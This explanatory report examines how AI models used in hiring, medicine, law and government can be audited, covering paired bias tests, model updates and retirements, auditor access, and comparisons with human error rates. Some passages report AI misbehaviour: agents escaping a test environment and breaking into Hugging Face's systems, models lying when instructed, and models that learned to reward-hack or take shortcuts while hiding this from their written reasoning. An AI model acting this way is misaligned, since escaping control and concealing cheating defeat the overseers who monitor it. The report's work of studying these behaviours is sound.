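Building a program also forces people to be specific, as Kleinberg and colleagues emphasize in *Algorithms as Discrimination Detectors* (2020). A police chief can say that the force wants good officers, but whoever trains a program to pick them has to choose something measurable to predict. A program that predicts how many arrests a candidate will make will favor different people from one that predicts a good rapport with the community. An auditor can ask whether that choice was reasonable.

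Kleinberg and colleagues accept that nobody can tell what such a program will do by reading its code. They argue that an auditor doesn't need to, as long as the auditor can run the program and examine the choices that went into it.

### Which conditions does a commercial language model meet?

Kleinberg and colleagues made this argument about programs that a firm trains for one kind of decision, using records of its past employees. It also depends on rules that would require the firm to keep the training data, the outcome it chose to predict and the list of information the program could use, and to let outsiders experiment with the program. An outsider could then repeat the training and check whether honest training would have produced the firm's program. Without such rules, they warn, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

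An employer that uses a commercial language model to rank applicants meets some of these conditions but not others:

| What an auditor needs | Program the firm trained itself | Commercial language model |
|---|---|---|
| A working copy to test | Available if the firm cooperates | Usually available through a paid account, for as long as the developer offers that version |
| The outcome it predicts | A stated measure, such as sales | None specific to hiring |
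| The information it uses | A fixed list | The application and the employer's instruction, plus anything the model learned in training |
| The training data | Records of past employees | Mostly secret |

The missing outcome is a serious gap. Developers train a language model to continue text and to give answers that people rate highly, so nobody chose what it should look for in an employee. The nearest substitute is the employer's instruction, which an auditor can read. But an instruction to pick the strongest candidates doesn't show how much weight the model gives to an applicant's university.

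The argument therefore applies well to finding out whether a model treats two applicants differently, but poorly to finding out why. An auditor can't examine the experiences that shaped a manager's judgment either, so on this point a language model is no harder to audit than a person, though it is harder to audit than a program the firm trained itself.

Kleinberg and colleagues also expected companies that sell algorithms to government agencies to resist disclosure, because it could reduce the value of their product. Developers of language models do withhold a lot of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the latest edition of an annual assessment, scores them out of 100 on what they disclose. The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the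 models after release.

Part of the fall may come from changes in the scoring. The 2025 edition added questions about how companies acquire data and monitor use, and it covered Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* reports that Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31. The different questions might account for some of that drop, but the addition of new companies can't. The evidence that disclosure is low is therefore stronger than the evidence for how far it has fallen.

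Disclosure also varies a lot between companies. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, four developers that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing how they build their models. An employer that expects an audit could consider this when choosing a supplier.

### How a paired test works

The experiment with the rejected saleswoman is a paired test. To run one on a language model, a tester takes these steps:

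1. Write a realistic file, such as a job application, and make a copy that differs in one attribute, such as the applicant's name.
2. Submit each version in a separate session with the same instruction, so that the model can't compare them.
3. Repeat this many times with different files and names, because a model can give different answers to the same question.
4. Subtract the decision on one version from the decision on the other (counting yes as 1 and no as 0), and average the differences.

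The number of pairs determines how small a bias the test can detect. With n pairs, the 95% margin of error is about

margin = 1.96 × s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the differences. If a model approves about half the files and its answers within a pair vary independently, s is about 0.71. A hundred pairs then give a margin of 14 percentage points, which would hide all but the largest biases. Ten thousand pairs give a margin of 1.4 points.

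Researchers also run paired tests on people. In an experiment that Kleinberg and colleagues cite, employers were much less likely to call back applicants with typically African American names than applicants with similar résumés and common white names. Such experiments can measure bias across a job market or a large firm, but they reveal little about one manager, who would soon notice the same résumé arriving under different names.

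A paired test detects only faults that depend on the attribute being changed. If a model gets a drug dose wrong whatever the patient's name, changing the name will not reveal the error. Testers also have to guess which attributes matter.

Bias can also work through an attribute the tester doesn't change. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, argue that studies of discrimination should look for any unjustified gap between similarly qualified people, even if the decision-maker never considers race. For example, a model may ignore applicants' race but strongly favor graduates of a few famous universities. It would pass a paired test on race but still disadvantage any group that rarely attends those universities, whether or not graduates of those schools do the job better.

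### The same test a year later

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) used this kind of test to find out how long an audit result stays true. Language models read a startup pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. The names signaled the founder's gender and one of six origins. Half the founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the other half the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology.

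These details produced 216 founder profiles, and each model judged every profile 25 times, or 5,400 calls per model. Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and six in September 2026. In October 2026, six models judged the original pitch again along with five new ones. The whole study took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 runs with the original pitch. Across the six pitches, the preference was statistically clear in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch, and all three exceptions involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Facchini doesn't call the preference unfair, since investors might have good economic reasons for it, but asks whether a measurement of the preference would still hold a year later.

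OpenAI's GPT-4.1 provides the cleanest test, because OpenAI still offered the same dated version after a year and Facchini sent it the same text. On average, elite founders received €16,950 more in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026. That gap fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and the gap favoring founders with French names over those with white American names fell from 0.30 to zero. Ordinary variation over a few weeks seems to be much smaller, since the elite gap was 0.38 when Facchini repeated the test five weeks later.

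However, the evidence for a change in the overall pattern is stronger than for a change in any one preference. A joint test of nine effects found a difference between the two years (p = 0.005), but none of the nine changed significantly on its own under the strictest test. That test treats the study's 36 names, rather than its thousands of calls, as the independent observations. This is sensible because calling a model 5,400 times measures its response to those 36 names precisely but reveals less about its response to other names.

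Facchini also can't say why GPT-4.1's answers changed. The 2025 data didn't record which model answered each call, and OpenAI says it changes its infrastructure a few times a year in ways that can affect the output of an unchanged model. An employer using GPT-4.1 would have seen the same model name throughout.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 changed faster. Its preference for elite founders rose from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations in five weeks, although Facchini used the same settings. Facchini repeated the test only once for each model, so the rise could be normal variation between runs rather than a lasting change.

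### Retired models and short notice

By June 2026, three of the four original models were no longer available where Facchini had tested them:

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice the company promises | Notice it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | Shutdown due January 14, 2027 | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down June 1, 2026 | None for stable versions | 3.5 months |
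| Mistral Large (November 2024 version) | Retired May 31, 2026 | 6 months | 3 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, on Together AI's service | Withdrawn from that service May 14, 2026 | 2 to 3 weeks | Only the removal date is known |

Facchini read the policies and contracts of six companies and found promised notice periods of zero to six months. In the two cases where promised and actual notice could be compared, OpenAI and Mistral each gave half the notice they had promised. OpenAI's policy allows a shorter period for safety or compliance reasons, but it gave no reason in this case. None of the contracts guaranteed that a particular model would stay the same.

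A provider can also replace a model while keeping the old name in use. Since October 8, 2026, Google has sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It announced this in a changelog, but nothing in the model's responses indicates it. An auditor who had tested the older model could keep requesting it by name without realizing that the requests now went to a different model.

An organization can avoid these problems by running a model with public weights on its own computers, since nobody else can then change it. The organization would have to maintain the system itself and might have to accept a weaker model.

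### What does this mean for a yearly audit?

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers to have an independent auditor test their AI hiring tools for bias. Employers can rely on each audit for up to a year. Suppose four employers had each built a tool on one of Facchini's four original models and had the tools audited on September 14, 2025. Three of the employers would have lost their model within nine months. If those three had switched to the successor models without new audits, they would have spent the last three or four months of the year relying on tests of models they no longer used.

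Some of the old results would still have been roughly right. For example, an audit that reported only a preference for elite founders would have been correct about every successor. But the size and form of the preference changed, and those changes can determine whether a tool passes.

DeepSeek's 2025 model funded about 62% of founders who had attended elite universities and 55% of the others, while its 2026 successor funded about 91% and 57%. University attendance isn't a protected characteristic, but if an auditor applied the American four-fifths test for hiring discrimination to these rates, the older model would pass with a ratio of 0.89 and the newer one would fail with 0.63.

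An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have reached the opposite conclusion. Among founders who received funding, the gap between elite founders and the rest fell from about €30,400 to €9,400. DeepSeek's newer model gave elite founders only slightly more than other funded founders, but it funded them much more often. A yearly audit therefore needs to test both the funding decision and the amount, even if last year's bias appeared in only one.

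Facchini recommends repeating an audit whenever the model changes and labeling every response with the model that produced it. In October 2026, one test run of 5,400 calls to Claude took just over an hour, so an employer could save its test files and rerun them after every update. But a full audit also involves interviews, documents and legal review, and can take several months.

*Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) proposes that a model's owner tell the auditor in advance which kinds of model it may switch to. The auditor could then identify which of these would leave the measured gap between groups unchanged. This would suit a bank that builds its own models better than an employer that rents one, because the employer doesn't know what the developer will release next.

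Audits of people also go out of date when hiring managers leave or receive new instructions, and repeating a résumé experiment takes months. But an employer normally knows when it has replaced a manager, while it may not know that a supplier has replaced a model.

### How much access does an auditor need?

To run a paired test, an auditor only needs to submit cases and read the answers. Some auditors also want to see inside the model, but companies resist this because it could expose trade secrets or personal information.

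In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured what each of these resources adds to an audit. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to act as auditors, and varied the number of queries each probe could use, the probe's size, and how much of the audited model it could see. At the lowest level of access, a probe saw only the model's answer. At higher levels it also saw the numerical score behind the answer and then the model's internal layers, starting with the one nearest the output.

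The first task was to measure bias. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small programs to make yes-or-no predictions about artificial cases from two groups. A probe received 4 to 100 cases with a program's answers and had to estimate the difference between the program's average predictions for the two groups. For all but the smallest probes, using more cases reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Seeing inside the program reduced it by only 1 to 3 points. This makes sense because the difference can be calculated from the program's answers alone.

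Another task was to detect manipulated answers. When an auditor asks about a rejected applicant, a dishonest company might send back the program's answer for a similar applicant it had approved. Goyal and colleagues simulated this with 1,500 small programs. Given one case and the reported answer, a probe had to classify whether the program had produced that answer for that case.

Each probe's score was the chance that it would rate a random manipulated answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing would score 0.50. Probes given only yes or no scored about 0.50, regardless of how many queries or how much computing power they had. On average, access to the numerical score added 0.08. Access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. An auditor with full access would therefore do much better than chance but still often be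 wrong about a single answer.

Such manipulation can be hard to spot because a company may need to change very few answers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, calculate how many for an audit that compares approval rates:

answers to change ≥ (amount of the gap to hide) × (number of cases in the smaller group)

If an audit uses 200 cases in each group, a company could hide one percentage point of bias by changing two answers, and ten points by changing 20. Godinot and colleagues suggest making the company answer a much larger set of cases without telling it which ones the auditor will use. The company would then have to change many more answers, which would make the manipulation easier to catch.

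In the final task, Goyal and colleagues tested whether a probe could be used to distinguish language models' lies from their honest replies. They used four models with 24 billion to 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Each model had said whether various statements were true, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. The researchers counted a reply as a lie if the model had been told to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise got right.

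With 3,000 example conversations but no access to the internal layers, the probes scored 0.90 on average. With access to one internal layer, they scored 0.92 using only 100 examples and 0.98 using 3,000. Access to more layers barely raised the score. But the probes had learned to recognize one kind of lie, and on other kinds, such as falsely denying knowledge to a user who intended harm, even probes with full access averaged only 0.67.

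These probes might miss hallucinations, because a model that invents a birthday isn't contradicting an answer it normally gets right. The first two tasks also involved programs far smaller than a language model, so the exact figures may not carry over. Still, the results suggest that an auditor measuring bias should ask to run many queries before asking to see inside the model, though an auditor with reason to doubt the company's answers does need to see inside it.

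Companies often decide what outsiders can examine. In 2026, autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any nonpublic information from their report.

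### Can a model's explanation serve as evidence?

A language model will readily explain its decisions, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. These accounts are not reliable enough for auditors to skip much of the testing, because a model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and the reasons it gives may be plausible without being the real ones.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning includes what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favored a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted option, the hint had probably caused the change, so an accurate account of the model's reasoning should have mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned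 it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. An auditor who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning would have thought the model had improved much more than it had. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect in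 an earlier OpenAI experiment, in which a model penalized for writing about its plans to cheat on programming tasks learned to cheat without mentioning them.

Written reasoning is therefore more useful for what it includes than for what it leaves out. If a model writes that it is about to take a shortcut and then takes it, that is good evidence of what happened. If the reasoning doesn't mention an applicant's race, race may still have affected the decision.

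People's explanations have the same weakness. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None of them gave position as a reason, and when the researchers asked directly, nearly all denied that it had influenced them. The experiments on people and models are too different to show which are less accurate about their reasons in general.

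A human decision-maker has some advantages as a witness. A manager may remember the applicant, and a lawyer can compare the manager's testimony with emails from the time. If somebody asks a language model in a new session why it rejected an applicant last month, it has no memory of the decision and can only generate a reason that fits the file.

But an auditor can test a model's explanation by experiment. Suppose a model's explanation for rejecting an applicant is a two-year gap in her employment. The auditor can fill the gap with an ordinary job, submit each version a thousand times, and compare the approval rates. If the rate rises from 10% to 70%, the gap mattered a great deal. If it stays at 10%, the explanation may be false, or the applicant may have had another weakness that was enough to disqualify her. To find out which, the auditor can remove the other weakness and compare approval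 rates with and without the gap.

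## How do the error rates compare with those of existing systems?

The comparison depends on the task. AI tools have outscored lawyers on legal research questions, but they made more errors than doctors when summarizing hospital stays. Some of the processes AI might replace also have high error rates, although those rates vary greatly depending on what counts as an error.

### Judging AI by what it replaces

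Defenders of AI want to judge it against the error rate of the system it would replace rather than against perfection. For example, a benefits office that rejects an AI system for getting 5% of cases wrong may be keeping a process that gets 10% wrong.

In 2023, Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies entrepreneurship, extended this argument to people who have nobody to ask. In *The Best Available Human Standard*, he asks whether the best AI a person can use would solve a problem better than the best human who could help. A would-be founder with an experienced business partner should listen to that partner, but many founders have none. "For many people, the Best Available Human is nobody," he writes about education, health care and mental health.

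Mollick thought the models of the time couldn't yet do work in those three fields well or safely, and he did not claim that they had met his standard there. He wanted experts to test them quickly because people were already using them.

Researchers led by the Oxford Internet Institute have since run a randomized trial on medical advice. According to Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026), people who asked AI about symptoms made no better decisions than people who used other methods, such as an ordinary internet search. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of the test cases, but people using them did so in only about a third.

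The trial shows two problems with Mollick's standard. People without a doctor can usually still use a search engine, so AI is rarely their only option. A model's own error rate also may not predict how often its users make mistakes, because they may leave out a symptom or misread the answer.

### What makes a comparison fair?

A fair comparison of error rates gives people and AI the same task and the same information. A doctor who has examined a patient has information that isn't in the files a model works from. Reviewers should also apply the same definition of an error to both, since one reviewer may count a missing detail as a mistake and another may see it as good editing.

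The comparison should measure both the number of errors and their severity. It should also evaluate each process with its usual checks in place, such as a doctor's review of an AI draft or a senior colleague's review of a junior lawyer's research.

Few studies meet all these conditions. Researchers often compare raw AI output with finished human work, or measure only the AI's errors.

### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

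Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, first tried automatic reminders based on fixed rules. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how these worked poorly across the variety of cases its clinicians saw. Penda's newer tool, AI Consult, uses an OpenAI model to read what the clinician enters during a visit and offers advice when there might be a mistake.

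The 2025 study covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to OpenAI, which was Penda's partner in the research. This comparison is useful because the clinics have to decide whether to give their staff the tool. But the doctors who judged the visits worked from the clinicians' notes. If the tool led clinicians to write fuller notes, some of the measured improvement may reflect better notes rather than better care.

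In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a later randomized trial that tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. Among the 9,347 patients analyzed, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group.

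Those raw figures make AI look slightly worse, but the two groups attended different mixes of clinics. One clinic supplied 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the non-AI group, while another supplied 90 and 585. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. The 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't establish a benefit. The estimated difference was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

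Expert reviewers of 2,000 visits did rate the recorded diagnoses and treatment plans more highly in the AI group. Both studies' findings could therefore be correct, since many of the mistakes the tool prevents may not affect how a patient feels two weeks later. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, and the researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients.

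Agweyu and colleagues also had experts examine 1,000 of the tool's most serious warnings. The experts rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%. The experts thought the clinician's response was unjustified in 72% of cases. These clinicians seem to have failed to use a lot of good advice, whereas reviewers in other experiments accepted too much bad advice, so a hospital can't work out a tool's effect from its error rate alone.

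### Summaries of hospital stays

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams, Raghu Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo on 100 hospital stays in San Francisco. The model used the notes from each stay to write the narrative part of a discharge summary, which tells the patient's next doctor what happened in the hospital. Physicians compared the AI's narratives with the physicians' originals and checked both against the notes, without knowing who had written which.

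| Errors per summary | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions | 1.75 | 0.86 |
| Inaccuracies | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Hallucinations | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| All errors | 2.91 | 1.82 |

The AI made 60% more errors than the physicians, and omissions account for about four fifths of the difference. It invented things no more often than they did, but this comparison may make the AI look better than it was. Reviewers may have counted it as a hallucination when a physician correctly remembered something that wasn't in the notes.

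The average error was equally serious in both sets, at about 1.3 on a harm scale from 0 to 7. But the AI's summaries contained more errors, and reviewers rated their overall potential for harm at 0.84, compared with 0.36 for the physicians' summaries, though both scores are low. The reviewers rated the two sets about equal in overall quality, partly because the AI's were more concise and coherent. Asking doctors only which version they preferred would therefore not have revealed the difference in errors.

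The study compared unreviewed AI drafts with physicians' finished summaries. A reviewer would have to remove 37% of the AI's 2.91 errors to match the physicians' 1.82. In published tests, human reviewers have removed from about a third to almost nine tenths of errors, so an AI draft with human review could turn out better or slightly worse than a physician's own summary. Reviewers find omissions the hardest errors to notice.

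In April 2025, clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of discharge summaries, each pair with one written by a physician and one generated by AI. They rated the two versions similarly for correctness, but the AI's as less complete. Both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and 85.3% of the AI's, according to *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*.

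Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, compared records for 256 poisoning patients in China. Senior physicians' records averaged 1.38 errors, compared with 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 2.56 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Again, most of the gap came from omissions. The physicians invented details about as often as the models did, and one recorded blood pressure drugs that the patient never received. The paper's significance tests don't match its tables, so its claim that the models' records were significantly more likely to contain a high-harm error is unreliable. Its averages still suggest that newer models haven't closed the gap in omissions.

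### Lawyers and AI on the same questions

Lawyers did worse than AI in Vals AI's *VLAIR*, a study of legal research from October 2025. Law firms supplied 200 questions about American law, with model answers. Lawyers from a separate firm answered them within two weeks and could use any research tool except generative AI. ChatGPT and three specialist legal products answered the same questions. Lawyers and law librarians then graded the answers without knowing who had written them.

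The AI products scored 74% to 78% and the lawyers 69%. Accuracy made up half of each score, the quality of the cited sources 40%, and presentation 10%. A correct answer could therefore lose points for poor citations, so the scores can't be converted directly into error rates. The lawyers also wrote shorter answers, which may have left out points in the reference answer that a client wouldn't need.

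The lawyers received fewer scores of zero and seem to have given more partly correct answers, which a client may prefer to a higher average. They also did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly where the answer required judgment or an understanding of context.

Vals AI reports that the AI products outscored the lawyers on 150 of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of nine points where they did better. Those margins would put AI about 21 points ahead across all the questions, but the published overall scores, which are the safer evidence, show a lead of five to nine points.

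The choice of products may also have favored AI, because companies could withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, which a vendor with good results had little reason to do. The study's findings therefore apply to four products answering self-contained questions. They don't show how often a law firm's finished advice would be wrong with or without AI, because nobody in the study could ask a follow-up question or have a colleague review the answer.

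### How accurate are asylum decisions without AI?

In 2024, Britain's Home Office tested a language model that summarizes transcripts of asylum interviews. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that caseworkers took 23 minutes (32%) less to review transcripts when they had the summaries. Specialists checked every summary before use and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or incomplete.

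It is hard to tell whether 9% is high, because the Home Office didn't measure how often caseworkers miss or misremember something when they read a transcript themselves. It did sample final decisions and found similar quality with and without the tool. But the specialists had already removed the worst summaries, so the result may not hold if caseworkers receive those too.

The tool went into regular use in April 2026. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) says caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. Norris also describes routine quality checks and a way to report errors, but no check of every summary like the one in the pilot.

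Inspectors have measured the quality of asylum decisions as a whole. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, gives the grades for 3,040 decisions sampled in the year to October 2025. Depending on the definition, the error rate was anywhere from 6% to 46%:

| What counts as a faulty decision | Share of sampled decisions |
|---|---|
| At least one significant or critical error | 46% |
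| At least one critical error, so nobody can rely on the outcome without further work | 24% |
| A critical error and a probably wrong outcome, or a critical error in an area such as safeguarding | 6% |

Even the broadest figure is uncertain. The Home Office calculated that 62% of decisions were satisfactory over the same period, while the inspectors calculated 54%, and they couldn't reconcile the two. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, found significant or critical errors in 42% of decisions sampled in the year to May 2025, according to the immigration information service EIN.

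The 6% also looks low compared with the results of appeals. *A quick one from me on the stats*, a commentary on the official figures, notes that 39% of the asylum appeals that tribunals decided between July and September 2025 succeeded. This suggests that the Home Office's graders miss some wrong outcomes, but it doesn't mean that 39% of all decisions were wrong. Only people whom the Home Office refused have reason to appeal, those with strong cases may be more likely to do so, and a tribunal may hear new evidence.

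The comparison also depends on the year chosen. The Home Office met or came close to its target of 75% satisfactory decisions between July 2019 and December 2020. Tuckett attributes the later decline to rushed recruitment, short training and pressure to clear cases. An AI tool would outperform the caseworkers of 2025 more easily than those of 2020, though better training might improve decisions as much as the tool would. Judging AI against an existing service has this weakness in general, because an institution can make AI look good by letting that service deteriorate.

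Some of the 2025 decisions also involved AI. In the inspectors' survey, 15% of 252 caseworkers reported using AI tools other than the two official ones, and the inspectors found that some staff had used ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot inappropriately in interviews and decision letters. Each year it may become harder to find decisions made without AI to use as a baseline.

### Misquoted papers and mistaken payments

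Scientists misreported one another's work long before generative AI existed. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) combined earlier studies that checked whether cited papers supported the statements citing them. About a quarter of the citations had some error, and roughly half of those errors were serious. Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, cited a more recent estimate of 17% in a speech quoted by Schneider.

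In the largest study of Google's AI Overviews, 11% of claims had no support or only contested support in the cited pages. That is lower than the 17% figure for medical researchers, but a researcher may be summarizing a difficult trial while an overview may be repeating a football score. The figures therefore don't show that Google's AI would be more accurate at the same task. The 17% figure does show that readers can't assume a human author's references support the text.

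Government payments provide another baseline. US federal agencies estimated that they made about $162 billion in improper payments in fiscal 2024, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending. These are payments that an agency shouldn't have made or that it made in the wrong amount, including underpayments. The total also includes payments that reviewers couldn't confirm were correct because they didn't have enough paperwork.

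Missing or insufficient documentation accounted for nearly four fifths of the $31 billion estimate of improper Medicaid payments. Some of those payments would have been proper with the right paperwork, so the estimate is not a measure of fraud, or even of money lost.

The measure also leaves out important errors. Some large programs report no estimate. When an agency wrongly turns someone away, it makes no payment, so the mistake generally doesn't appear in the total. Colorado's faulty rule for cancer patients could have done great harm while barely affecting an improper payment rate.

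Food stamps have a separate published error rate, which was 10.9% in fiscal 2024, counting both overpayments and underpayments. That rate is a share of the money, not of households, so an AI system that made mistakes in 5% of cases might be better or worse than the existing process, depending on the size of its mistakes. Comparing the two would require converting both rates to the same unit.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and Horizon

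Three government scandals show that conventional software, with no language model, can also repeat an error thousands of times without anyone correcting it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, checked welfare payments against annual income records from the tax office. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, although benefits depended on earnings in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while unemployed. The government treated the apparent overpayment as a debt unless the person could disprove it, sometimes with payslips from years before. It raised about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against some 433,000 people.

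Any official could understand that calculation. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law, and tribunal members began rejecting debts based on it in 2017. Those decisions weren't public, and the government didn't appeal them. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, while facing a challenge in the Federal Court.

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a fraud detection system called MiDAS in October 2013. It looked for discrepancies in people's records and sent them questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked. If they didn't reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud, and the agency could demand repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. The agency ended fully automated findings in 2015. It later reviewed 40,195 findings made by the software alone and found that 85% were wrong.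 Of another 22,589 findings that involved staff, 44% were wrong. The review took until 2017, and a settlement for the victims followed in 2022.

Britain's Post Office began using Fujitsu's Horizon accounting system in 1999. Bugs made money appear to be missing from local branches, and the Post Office blamed the people who ran them. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon data. The High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs could have caused the shortfalls, and legislation overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024.

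Fujitsu's engineers kept a log of known errors in Horizon. But the people running the branches couldn't read it, and many said the helpline told them nobody else had the same problem. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the defendants couldn't get that evidence.

A predictable system with good records can therefore go uncorrected for years if the people who understand the fault have no reason to act and the people it harms can't see the records. This weakens the claim that generative AI is uniquely hard to audit. In all three cases, institutions made the errors hard to expose by putting the burden of proof on the accused.

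But fixed rules made errors easier to correct. Once Australia's government accepted that averaging was unlawful, it could search for the debts based on that method and refund them. If a language model misreads some payslips and not others, officials can't find the victims by searching for one faulty rule. They would have to recheck the cases, which is possible only if they kept the payslips and the model's output.

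### Is half the error rate always better?

Suppose caseworkers at a benefits office get 10% of claims wrong, and their mistakes are spread evenly among applicants. An AI system gets only 5% wrong, but all its mistakes affect applicants who speak one minority language. Those applicants file a tenth of the claims, so the AI gets half of their claims wrong.

Now suppose everyone with a wrong decision asks the office to decide again. A second caseworker decides independently and gets 10% of these cases wrong. The AI repeats all its mistakes, which is an extreme case of shared errors. The last column of the table shows the results if cheap decisions also lead the office to handle three times as many claims, with the same mix of applicants.

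| | Caseworkers | AI, same volume | AI, triple volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims decided | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Correct decisions | 90,000 | 95,000 | 285,000 |
| Error rate for the language minority | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Still wrong after a second decision | 1,000 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

At the same volume, the AI makes half as many mistakes as the caseworkers, but it leaves five times as many people with a wrong result after they ask for a second decision. Members of the language minority would be better off with the caseworkers and everyone else with the AI, a difference that an average over all applicants doesn't show.

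Tripling the volume while only halving the error rate produces more wrong decisions than the caseworkers made. Whether this is worse depends on where the extra 200,000 claims came from. If those people would otherwise have waited years for a decision, Mollick's argument applies, and 190,000 of them now have a correct one. If the office is rechecking people who already had correct decisions, as a fraud detection program might, the extra volume produces 10,000 new mistakes with much less benefit.

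Which system does better also depends on how soon somebody notices the problem. A mistake that affects one group should be easier to find than scattered mistakes if the office records applicants' language and compares results by language. If the office finds the problem after a month and sends that group's claims back to caseworkers, it makes about 1,300 wrong decisions in the year at the original volume, compared with 10,000 if caseworkers had decided every claim. If the problem lasts four years, as Robodebt did, the office makes 20,000 wrong decisions, all affecting the same minority. Caseworkers would have made 40,000 over that time, but only 4,000 would have affected that group.

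The British asylum pilot couldn't rule out a pattern like this, because it had too few cases to test every group. The Home Office found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) raises the question of how the 9% of faulty summaries were distributed by nationality and language. If they were concentrated in interviews conducted through certain interpreters, for example, those applicants would have faced an error rate much higher than 9%.
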